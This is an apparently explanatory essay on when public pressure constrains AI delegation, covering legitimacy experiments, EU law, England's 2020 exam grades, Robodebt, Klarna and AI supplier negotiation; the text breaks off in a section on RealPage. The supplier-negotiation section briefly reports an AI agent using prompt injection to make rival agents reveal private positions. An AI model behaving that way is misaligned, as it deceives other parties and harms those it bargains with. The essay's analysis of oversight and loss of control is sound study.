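# Consequential AI decisions that no public audience ever sees

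## Why public demand for a human decision-maker needs an audience

Companies, public authorities and armed forces increasingly let computer systems make decisions that people used to make, such as who gets a loan, which streets the police patrol and when to sell a share. This is delegation, even when a person still signs the form at the end. Many people resist delegation when the outcome affects them, and accept a decision as legitimate only if a human makes it or at least answers for it. This legitimacy demand can slow the spread of AI into decision-making, because an organisation that ignores it risks losing customers, votes or lawsuits.

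*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) adopts Mark Suchman's definition, under which an organisation is legitimate when people see its actions as proper by the norms of their society. The paper also lists benefits to a company of being seen this way, including loyal customers, more leeway from politicians and people who comply without resistance. Both the perception and the benefits come from outsiders who know what the company is doing. Outsiders cannot see a decision as improper if they don't know about it. A decision's audience is the outsiders who know of it and could object to it.

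From this dependence follows an argument about where public pressure can restrain the use of AI and where it cannot:

1. Legitimacy demand slows delegation only where people know of the decision, where it affects someone identifiable, where outsiders can trace it to a machine and the machine's owner, and where the objectors have some leverage.
2. Dealings between businesses, companies' internal operations, trading, military systems and research inside AI companies usually lack at least one of these conditions.
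3. The decisions that matter most for keeping advanced AI under control fall mainly in those areas.
4. So the decisions that matter most for control mainly escape the pressure.

Control means that people can reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, and loss of control means that they no longer can.

The four conditions are this reference's own tool for sorting cases, and they have no standing in the research literature. An example of each:

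- People know of the decision. A driver who gets a computer-issued speeding fine knows there is something to contest, while a job applicant whose CV no person ever opened usually does not.
- It affects someone identifiable. A refused mortgage has a name on it; a price that is a penny too high for a million shoppers has none.
- Outsiders can trace it to a machine and its owner. A traveller stuck at a gate can see the face-recognition camera and still have no idea whether the airport, the airline or the border police runs it.
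- The objectors have leverage. Customers can move their money and voters can turn out a minister, but people living under another country's bombs can do neither to its defence ministry.

Some of these conditions are stricter than others. The need for an identifiable victim is probably a matter of degree, since people do campaign on behalf of strangers, animals and future generations. Conditions can also change. A leak, a lawsuit or an accident can suddenly give a hidden decision an audience, and what matters then is whether anyone can still reverse it. Specialist overseers, such as regulators, trading partners, insurers, auditors, investors and outside evaluators, can also restrain an organisation without the general public hearing of the matter, so a decision that escapes legitimacy demand may still be tightly controlled.

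The claim about which decisions matter most is the hardest to establish. It rests on the reasoning that people lose control of an AI system by giving it more to do with fewer checks, and that organisations competing on speed, such as rival armies or companies racing to build the next AI system, are the most tempted to do this. A chatbot that handles refunds has little bearing on whether anyone can shut down a powerful system. A sceptic can answer that consumer products reach far more people, and that a society can come to depend on them so heavily that it can't realistically switch them off.

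An AI system makes some of the decisions that the public never sees, such as scoring a patient's place in a queue. People make others about the system, such as whether to buy it, whether to let it act without a doctor's review, or whether to drop an existing review because it slows things down. A patient may know that software ranked her but never learn that the hospital stopped checking the rankings. A ministry can also announce a new AI programme publicly while nobody outside sees any of the decisions the system makes. Choices about delegation probably matter more for control of AI, since each one determines how thousands of later decisions are made.

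### What people want when they can see the decision

The argument depends on the assumption that people want a human to decide. Experiments test this better than opinion polls because an experimenter can keep the decision the same and change only who makes it.

For *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), Starke and Lünich surveyed 572 unpaid volunteers from a German online panel in April 2019. The sample was not representative. Participants read a short text about the European Union's annual budget and all saw the same pie chart of the spending. Some read that EU politicians set the budget, some that an AI system did, and the rest that the system proposed it and the politicians passed it. They then rated how much say citizens had, how fair and appropriate the process was, how well the budget would meet its goals, and whether they accepted it.

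The algorithm on its own came last on every measure. The gaps were small. On meeting the goals, it scored 3.15 out of 5, against 3.37 for the politicians, but the two researchers had predicted that it would beat them on that question, and the budget was identical. Respondents rated the politicians higher without admiring the all-politician arrangement, which they gave only 1.90 out of 5 for citizens' say. The mixed arrangement matched the politicians on everything except citizens' say, so a political sign-off on a machine's proposal recovered most of the lost legitimacy. This is a problem for anyone who expects the demand for legitimacy to slow delegation, because a sign-off can be a formality.

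The stakes of a decision also matter, though less than they first appear to. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to each rate thirty short scenarios about decisions by public bodies. Respondents used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how much they agreed that each decision was legitimate. One group of 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and another 305 rated the same decisions by human officials. In an earlier test, 400 people had judged how critical each type of decision was to someone's life, rating road repairs lowest and parole and health care highest.

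| Decision | Average rating of the program | Fall from potholes, program | Fall from potholes, human officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | +1.88 | – | – |
| Where police patrol | −5.47 | 7.51 | 2.45 |
| Which schools get funds | −7.78 | 9.59 | 7.29 |
| Who gets health services | −11.27 | 13.29 | 12.02 |
| Who gets parole | −13.49 | 13.55 | 9.84 |

The program's ratings drop as the stakes rise, but the right-hand column shows most of the same drop for human officials. On a 200-point scale, the program's ratings fall further than the officials' by about one point for health services, four for parole and five for policing. Waldman and Martin read the program's drop as a link between importance and the legitimacy of algorithms, but people judge important decisions more harshly whoever makes them. Mistakes lower ratings even more. Programs that erred in 10% of cases averaged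 +17.74, and programs that erred in half of them averaged −25.61.

Apart from errors, a single sentence at the end of the scenario moved the ratings most. If it mentioned that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, the program averaged +8.94, well above the −8.72 that human officials received. If the organisation only notified citizens that a computer decides, the average was −3.86. With neither notice nor oversight, it was −26.39. Oversight raised ratings most for parole and policing and hardly at all for potholes. Respondents could dislike an organisation that told nobody about its program only because the researchers had told them about it, whereas citizens living under such an arrangement would not have known there was anything to react to.

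In nine surveys on decisions by companies, Martin and Waldman found a similar result on importance. They also found that notices and impact statements did not generally make a decision look more legitimate, but a right of appeal did when the outcome was bad.

Other researchers got different results when they let people choose their decision-maker. Bambauer and Risch's *Worse Than Human?* presented more than 4,000 Americans with one of four everyday situations: a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, or a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. The survey randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm, described the merits of both, and offered a switch. When error rates were unknown and all else was equal, 65% wanted the human. But according to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a summary by the two law professors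 themselves, 52.2% chose the algorithm overall, and 61% did when it was cheaper or paid out more. For the traffic fine, 56% preferred a person. The algorithm was preferred by 56.4% for the gift card and by 58.4% for the bank loan, even though a loan is a serious matter.

Defaults also affected people's choices. Of those the survey first assigned to an algorithm, 62% stayed with it. An organisation that uses an algorithm by default and offers a human on request can therefore expect many people to stay with the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch did not test more serious decisions, such as criminal sentencing, and they warn against applying their results to such decisions.

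Dividing money fairly is a moral question, and earlier research had led Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, to expect that people would want a human to do it. Their 212 participants came from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers, and 98% were students. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. Each was then paired with a random partner and voted on whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. The human was another participant, who was paid a flat fee. The algorithm drew on what 506 people in an earlier survey had called fair.

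Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. The researchers suspected that fear of bias explained this, so in some sessions they revealed which of two paintings each person preferred, a trivial detail known to make people favour their own side. The share rose only to 64%. Yet once participants saw the results, they were slightly happier with human decisions, even after the researchers allowed for the money at stake. They were most annoyed by divisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness, which made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions and 3% of the humans'.

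In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) separated the desire for a good outcome from the desire to keep the final say. They used a conjoint design, in which people compare two options that each combine several features. Every participant compared a human expert with an algorithm. Either could have a high or low promised return, and either could give advice or make the decision. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), with 4 meaning indifference.

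When 211 people imagined investing in the stock market, they averaged 3.75, which is no significant lean. Another 210, given a real pound to invest, averaged 4.09. In a third experiment, 210 people imagined using a dating service and leaned slightly but significantly towards the human, at 3.5. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.) Expected profit dominated the investment choices, and once the money was real, the final say had no detectable effect. In dating, the final say mattered more than the accuracy of the match, but participants wanted that say for themselves, which is different from wanting a human official to decide.

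So even where people can see a decision, their demand for a human varies with the context. It is mild in many everyday matters, people often give it up for a better price or fewer errors, and a human overseer frequently satisfies it. No simple rule about moral questions or high stakes explains all the results. The evidence is also limited because the samples are largely students, volunteers and paid online workers, and the German panel answered three years before ChatGPT appeared. More importantly for the argument about hidden decisions, none of these experiments described a contract between two companies, an order on a battlefield or a research programme at an AI company. It is therefore an assumption that people would insist on a human in such cases if they could see them.

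### Where European law requires a human

European Union law draws a similar line between decisions about people and most other decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, generally bans decisions made entirely by machine. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, notes that the law allows exceptions, for instance where a contract makes automation necessary or where the person explicitly consents. The regulation governs personal data, which both it and a note to *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act define as information about an identifiable natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. A baker who trades in her own name can therefore invoke Article 22 when a bank's software refuses her a loan, but a bakery chain that is a limited company cannot.

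Article 22 itself does have an audience. The European Commission proposed to loosen it in a package of amendments, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states left the change out. EDRi credits objections from campaigners, academics and data protection authorities. It is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but campaigners could see the proposal and knew whom to lobby.

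The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, separately requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design such a system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, override its output and stop it safely. This falls well short of requiring a human to make the decision. The Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only when the system identifies people remotely by biometrics, such as by recognising faces at a distance. National or EU law can waive even that requirement for policing and border control.

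The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act appear to be decisions that have an audience. They cover biometrics, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Critical infrastructure is the only heading that does not centre on individuals. The list includes credit scoring when the borrower is a natural person. It also includes software that influences voters, but expressly excludes campaign-planning tools whose output voters never encounter directly. It does not include automated trading, negotiations with suppliers or AI research.

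The Act does cover some of a company's internal operations. Software that hires, promotes or dismisses staff, or allocates tasks by their personal traits, counts as high-risk. The high-risk list is based on whether a system assesses people, even if it is only used inside a company. This may be less because of public pressure than because the oversight duty is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and exempts some research.

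As of December 2026, none of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet, so its oversight duty does not bind anyone, even for the most visible decisions about people. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, delayed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU product rules.

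Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, the boundary between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw in practice. The exclusion is consistent with the audience argument but gives it little support. Recital 24 bases the exclusion on the treaty provision that leaves national security to the member states, and on the role of international law in defence. The legislature has so little power over armies that it would probably have excluded military systems even if their use had a large public audience.

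## Exam grades, welfare debts and customer service: when people notice an automated decision

According to the first half of the argument, public pressure will constrain automated decisions in consumer services and government. England's 2020 exam grades fit that prediction closely. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which billed welfare recipients for debts with no lawful basis, fits it badly, and customer service at the Swedish payments company Klarna fits it only partly.

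### England's exam grades

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's school exams in England, including the A-levels that universities use to select 18-year-olds. He told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to award grades another way without letting results rise much above the previous year's. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have got, and for a ranking of the students in each subject. The teachers were generous, and Ofqual calculated in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that their grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top A-level grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year.

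Ofqual therefore used a formula to predict how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, and gave the grades out in the order of the teachers' ranking. For each grade the prediction was:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's students who got that grade or better in recent years. National patterns would predict shares p and q from students' exam results at 16, p for the school's past students and q for this year's. If this year's group did better at 16, q is larger than p and the prediction rises. The adjustment shrinks, through r, when the school has many students whose earlier results are missing.

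Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 students in one subject. Over the previous three years, 6.7% of its students had got an A*. The shares predicted from national patterns were 5.2% for those students and 6.5% for the new ones, and r was 0.89, so the school's share of A*s became 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%. That is 2.8 students out of 35, so the top three in the ranking got an A*. The next five got an A, and so on down to the student in 35th place, who failed because a few students at the school had failed in earlier years. Exam boards could still move borderline students later to bring the national totals into line. For a class of this size, the calculation did not use the grades that teachers had proposed.

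Where a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, since no statistical model can reliably predict the results of a handful of people. Students in small classes therefore benefited more from their teachers' generous grading, and private schools had many small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor defended the formula by arguing that unadjusted teachers' grades would have favoured private schools even more.

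Students got their A-level results on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Results as a whole were still better than in 2019, but some students had lost university places.

Board minutes summarised in Tes' *Revealed* (2020), together with a press timeline in the Inverness Courier's *From ‘mutant algorithms’ to resignations*, show how quickly the policy fell apart:

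- Tuesday 11 August: Scotland, which had used a similar model, withdrew all its lowered grades. That night Williamson's department announced that English students could appeal on the strength of their mock exams. Ofqual's board was still in a meeting about the idea.
- Wednesday 12 August: Williamson told the BBC that the system was "fair and robust".
- Thursday 13 August: Students received their results.
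- Friday 14 August: Ofqual's board agreed to appeals based on mock exams, but not to any grade above the one the teacher had proposed.
- Saturday 15 August: Williamson ruled out a U-turn in an interview with *The Times*. In the evening he asked Ofqual to reconsider its limit on appeals.
- Sunday 16 August: Ofqual's board met three times. It scrapped the limit, then concluded that it would be better to go back to the teachers' grades altogether. Williamson still preferred appeals.
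- Monday 17 August: At 4pm Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades.

All four conditions held from the first morning. Students across England learned their grades within hours of one another, and that same day Ofqual published the share of grades it had lowered. Newspapers could name the victims and tell their stories. In its report on a protest by about 300 students in Parliament Square, the Jersey Evening Post (2020) described Daisy Dewar, an 18-year-old who had grown up in care and had lost a scholarship to study medicine when her grades fell from A*AA to BCC. Protesters also knew whom to blame. At a smaller march two days earlier, they had chanted "sack Gavin Williamson", according to LBC's *Students march on Downing Street to protest 'complete injustice' of A-level results* (2020).

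The students' leverage came partly from their parents, who vote, and their schools, which took their side. Whittaker (2020), in *A-level results 2020*, reported that the head teachers' union wanted a government review and that almost half of sixth-form college principals thought the grades were "much lower" than the ones they had submitted. Scotland had just shown that a government could back down. The exam boards also already held a complete set of teachers' grades, so Ofqual could replace the formula's results within days. This ease of reversal probably mattered as much here as any of the four conditions.

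People had known for months that a formula was coming. Taylor told MPs that 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation had agreed with its aims. A week before results day, Ofqual (2020) told the education committee in a letter that it was holding back the full method because students might use it to work out their grades early. Michelle Meadows, then the deputy chief regulator, later said in Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* that people had not understood the true impact of what Ofqual was consulting on. So it made little difference that the public knew the algorithm existed, and the protests began once people knew how it had affected them.

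It is harder to tell whether the students wanted a human to decide. They also chanted "teachers not Tories", and teachers' grades did replace the formula's. But those grades were also generally higher, so it is hard to separate the objection to a formula from the objection to a bad result. The terms of the withdrawal suggest that the result mattered a good deal. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) announced that students would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, so students whose grades the formula had raised kept them, even though their teachers had given them lower ones.

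Another explanation Taylor gave MPs was that students would not accept a lower grade without having had the chance to sit an exam. He thought a better algorithm would have made little difference. He had relied on appeals to correct odd cases, such as a bright student at a school with poor past results. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, a right of appeal made bad outcomes more acceptable, but in August 2020 the promise of one calmed hardly anyone. If the formula had erred in the students' favour, it would probably have met far less resistance. Public pressure of this kind stops automated decisions that visibly hurt people, but it may not stop generous ones.

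### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015, according to a summary of the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. It covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

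How much benefit people were due depended on what they earned while receiving it. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the average with the income they had reported while on benefits. The department treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a full-time job from July to December, then studies from January to June, earning nothing and claiming a benefit. Her average over the year is A$500 a week. She truthfully reported zero for 26 weeks, yet the comparison makes it look as though she hid A$13,000. An article in The Conversation explains that averaging assumes steady earnings, which many people without standard full-time hours don't have, especially students, because the Australian tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

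The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade news site Mortgage Business. The Royal Commission, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, delivered its report in July 2023. In a statement the same day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its verdict that the scheme was a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

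England's grading formula hurt fewer people than Robodebt did, and less severely, but it lasted only four days, partly because its victims all got the news at once. English students received about 280,000 lowered grades in one morning. Robodebt's debts, spread evenly over its life, would have reached fewer than 8,000 people a month, in a country of some 25 million. A student with a bad grade could ask her classmates and learn within hours that it had happened to them too. A person with a debt notice had no such group to ask, and could not tell from one letter whether the department's method was wrong or she had made a mistake on a form years earlier. People also keep quiet about owing money to the welfare office, and the Commission found that the scheme had made many of those who received debts feel like criminals.

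The method itself was hard to see. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who later analysed the scheme's data for the Commission, told his university's magazine, the ANU Reporter, that he had warned in 2017 about averaging. At the time he thought "they can't possibly have done that". If a specialist found the method hard to believe, someone with only a single letter to go on had little chance of tracing her debt to faulty arithmetic.

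But isolation explains only the early part of the delay. Wilkie (2023), an independent member of parliament, recalls raising the alarm in public, with ministers and with the ombudsman as early as 2016, after hearing from many distressed constituents. By the end of that year the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The government still kept the scheme going for almost three more years, until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

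The critics lacked leverage. Welfare recipients cannot switch to another provider, and many of them depend on the department that is billing them. Those who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases. But each ruling settled only the debt of the person who had brought the case, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. Several oversight agencies held inquiries, but they did not stop it either.

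Backing down was also much more expensive than in England. Ofqual could switch to grades that already existed. The Australian government would lose the savings it had counted on if it abandoned Robodebt, and would face questions about the debts already collected. This may have mattered more than the victims' isolation. The two explanations are hard to separate, because if all 400,000 people had received their letters on the same day, they might have been able to force even an expensive reversal.

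Decisions made by public authorities can also go unnoticed by the public. Robodebt was run by an elected government whose ministers answered to parliament, yet its victims spent the first year or more as scattered individuals. Some government decisions, such as exam results, come to light all at once, but many more are like Robodebt's. Tax assessments, visa refusals and benefit checks arrive separately at thousands of addresses. The Standard reported that the Commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. Such a body can look at all the letters together, which no recipient can do.

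Neither scheme used AI in today's sense. Ofqual's formula combined tables of past results, and Robodebt's central step was a division. Neither system learned, chose its own method or generated text. Both are still relevant because the four conditions concern what people outside an organisation can find out and do, which depends little on how sophisticated the system is.

If anything, the simplicity of these systems helped their critics. Ofqual could publish its method with a worked example, and an accountant could show on paper why averaging fails. A person refused something by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, cannot redo the calculation, and the organisation that runs the model often can't explain the result either. Averaging lasted for over four years even though people could check it by hand, so a flawed system that nobody can check that way might last longer.

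### Klarna's customer service

Klarna lets shoppers buy now and pay later, and its customers contact it about refunds, missing parcels and payments. In 2024 it gave much of this work to an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to company figures reported in Sacra's investor research, *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also stopped hiring. According to Finextra, a financial news site, its workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000.

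In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). In February he had told an interviewer that AI could already do every job that humans do. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that by May he considered it critical for Klarna to be clear with customers that "there will be always a human".

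The plan was more modest than the retreat from AI that many headlines described. Klarna was testing a small group of people who could log in from home and take customer calls and chats when needed, in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup". He hoped that such workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through outside contractors. Klarna also told Fortune that it still did not replace employees who left, and that the freelance customer service agents were the exception.

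Siemiatkowski's own explanation is that the assistant answered cheaply but not well enough, so Klarna needed better human support alongside it. This is plausible, and he had little reason to invent a failure in a project he had boasted about. But if quality were the whole explanation, Klarna would probably have taken work away from the assistant, at least until it improved. Instead, Sacra reports that by early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. Klarna does not seem to have cut back its use, though part of the increase may come from a growing number of customers, so it does not prove that the assistant's share of conversations rose.

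Cost explains more of what Klarna kept. ITPro, a technology news site, notes that AI had cut the company's support costs, and freelancers who log in only at busy times are cheaper than a large permanent staff. On this account, Klarna spent a little on people where the assistant's failures were starting to drive customers away, and kept the savings everywhere else. The quality and cost explanations then largely overlap, since poor service matters to a company mainly because customers leave. Almost all the evidence comes from Klarna's own statements, so we can't tell from it how much each consideration mattered.

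Neither explanation requires customers to believe that a human ought to decide their case. Some may believe it, and the promise of a human seems partly meant for them, since Siemiatkowski explained that promise in terms of the brand. But a customer who asks for a person because the chatbot has misunderstood her three times wants her problem solved. Telling the two motives apart would require seeing whether customers still asked for people once the assistant answered as well as people do.

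*Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, July 2026) describes AI handling the large volume of routine questions and people handling complex or sensitive ones. Klarna's customers can reach a person because they know when they are dealing with a machine, know whose machine it is, and can shop elsewhere, but AI still does most of the work. Offering a person on request costs Klarna little if most customers stay with the assistant they start with, as people did in Bambauer and Risch's experiment. Klarna is also extending AI to new tasks, and on 17 November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a separate assistant that finds products, compares prices and makes the purchase for the customer (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

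## Rent-setting software and supplier negotiation: decisions between businesses

Klarna's customers can shop elsewhere if its chatbot annoys them, but a small company has less choice when its largest customer starts using one. The public rarely hears how companies bargain with each other. Pactum, a California company with Estonian founders, makes software that negotiates with a large company's suppliers. RealPage, based in Texas, makes software that recommends rents to landlords. Hardly anyone objected to Pactum's product, while RealPage's led to lawsuits and new state laws.

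### How Walmart's software negotiates

A large retailer has tens of thousands of suppliers and too few buyers to bargain with most of them. Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, told the trade news site Retail Dive during the pandemic that about 80% of these suppliers are too small for anyone to manage, so their contracts can go untouched for years. A 3% saving on a $100,000 contract is $3,000, which would not pay for many hours of a professional negotiator's time.

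The client sets limits before the software contacts any supplier. According to *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021), the client specifies the price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees it wants, the trade-offs it would accept, and the red lines the software must not cross. Pactum's analysts turn these preferences into a "value function", a measure of what each combination of terms is worth to the client. The software can then calculate, for instance, how much discount to give up for an extra month to pay. Remko van Hoek, a supply chain professor who studied Walmart's programme, said on a podcast from Walton College, the University of Arkansas's business school, that Walmart's buyers also choose which suppliers to approach and help write the scenarios. According to Pactum's product page *Capture savings*, anything outside the limits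 goes to the client's staff.

Rand demonstrated a negotiation with an imaginary cheese maker who sells a grocer $100,000 of cheese a year:

1. The cheese maker gets an email, clicks on a link and accepts the terms of service.
2. The chatbot tells him that he delivers on time 29% more often than his competitors but is 39% less profitable for the grocer. It suggests that he could sell in 200 stores instead of 160.
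3. It asks what he would change about the current deal. He wants to pay rebates once a year instead of monthly, and the chatbot asks for an 8.7% discount.
4. He refuses and offers 3%. The chatbot lowers its demand, but he still can't afford it.
5. It asks what else he could offer, such as later payment, exclusive rights to his cheese or smaller deliveries. He agrees to wait 60 days for his money instead of 30.
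6. The chatbot comes down to 4.8% and he accepts.

The supplier gives up $4,800 on every $100,000 of sales and waits an extra month to be paid, in return for a chance at 40 more stores. Nobody at the grocer has to approve this discount, because people there decided in advance which discounts would be acceptable.

Pactum announced in January 2023 that its chatbot had reached deals with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached, saving Walmart 3% on average, and could negotiate with 2,000 of them at once. Walmart then used it for smaller contracts for equipment such as shopping carts, not for goods on its shelves, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, reported that Walmart's AI was agreeing replenishment terms for frequently purchased,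 low-margin items without human approval. Those items seem to be goods for the shelves, so Walmart has probably expanded its use of the software.

### Why suppliers did not insist on a human

The suppliers knew they were negotiating with Walmart's chatbot, and their own money was at stake. They had everything the four conditions require except leverage, yet few seem to have asked for a person. Three in four preferred the AI to a human, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in Gizmodo's *Walmart Uses AI to Negotiate Shopping Cart Prices With Suppliers*.

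That figure may be unreliable. The published numbers on supplier satisfaction come from Walmart and Pactum, and an earlier figure from Rand, of over 70%, covered only suppliers who had interacted with the chatbot, not those who ignored the email. A small supplier may also hesitate to tell its largest customer that it dislikes the new system.

Even so, suppliers had a plausible reason to like the chatbot. Van Hoek pointed out that they would normally have had to accept Walmart's standard terms, and the chatbot at least let them discuss those terms. Walmart had not offered them a human negotiator before. Rand told Kahn that some vendors felt more "heard" by the software than they ever had by the company. Van Hoek has ties to the programme, having written it up with Walmart executives, and he helps other companies explore the software. But his account fits Schaap and colleagues' experiments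 on investment choices, in which people cared more about the expected profit than about who made the decision.

Suppliers also like being able to answer at their own pace, one of Pactum's founders told the business magazine Raconteur. Rand's demonstration included an option to speak to a human buyer. Suppliers with good personal connections have more to lose, because they can't build a relationship with a chatbot over dinner or golf. Darren Carithers, a Walmart executive, compared the software to self-checkout, which some shoppers love while others "want to go to a manned checkout and see a person".

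The law gives little help to suppliers who want a person involved. Revilla and Saenz, citing European rules, advise that AI must not send contracts to suppliers without human approval. Their advice seems stricter than the law, since neither Article 22 of the EU's data protection law nor the AI Act's high-risk list covers negotiations between companies.

### Where companies keep a human anyway

Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone now use AI at scale to negotiate and sign binding contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In a 2026 survey of 240 senior procurement leaders by Zycus, which sells purchasing software, 82% were open to AI agents negotiating purchases for them, but only 6% were already using them this way. Governance problems held them back more than technical ones. The financial case is also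 weaker than the sales material suggests. Gibson (2026), in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*, reports that AI delivered less value on purchasing costs than in other areas in a survey of 213 procurement executives by the research firm Gartner.

When a human still approves deals, it is usually because the buyer is cautious. At Maersk, an expert signs off on the final agreement. In an October 2026 podcast, reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, whose start-up Lio sells AI agents for purchasing, said that no client trusts a fully autonomous negotiator on the first day. At first, a person approves the agent's proposal in every round. As trust grows, clients let the agent negotiate alone over purchases worth thousands of dollars, then tens or hundreds of thousands. For long-term contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio always keeps a human expert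 involved. Keil considers the risk on small purchases close to zero because nobody would have negotiated them without the agent.

This may be too optimistic. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents built on nine large language models. The buyer had private information about how much it could sell, and the two sides bargained over a quantity and a total payment. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the usual safeguards, such as cost checks and human sign-off. Agents built on the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest.

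A simple program can prevent that error without a human by checking whether a contract makes a profit before anyone is bound by it. It is harder to notice when an agent has got a worse deal than it could have. When both sides used models from the same developer, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Instructions mattered even more. How patient each agent was told to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. Both agents knew these settings in the experiment, but a real supplier usually would not, so it could not tell how much they had cost it.

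Some agents also cheat. PYMNTS describes a competition of over 180,000 negotiations in which one agent used prompt injection, text written to make another AI follow someone else's instructions, to get its opponents to reveal their private positions. Self-interest gives companies good reason to guard against attacks and errors that cost them money, whether or not the public is watching, but little reason to look for errors that cost only their suppliers.

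### How RealPage's software recommended rents

RealPage began building up its rent-setting software, YieldStar, in the early 2000s. In October 2022, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation into how it worked. Landlords who used RealPage's products supplied it with data, including the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay, which often differ from advertised rents. The software estimated how demand would respond to a change in price, taking into account the size of the apartment, how many others would soon be empty and how full the landlord wanted the building to be. It also used nearby competitors' rents, for instance those within half a mile or a mile. It then recommended a price for each vacant apartment every day. Landlords couldn't look up a rival's private data, but that data could influence the rent the software recommended to them.

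Sometimes the most profitable rent leaves more apartments empty. A landlord who lets 97 out of 100 apartments at $1,500 a month takes in $145,500. If the rent goes up by 6%, to $1,590, and two more apartments stand empty, the income rises to $151,050. In 2017, Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, told investors that one company had aimed to fill 97% or 98% of its apartments, but with RealPage's YieldStar software it settled for 95% and its revenue rose by 3% to 4%.

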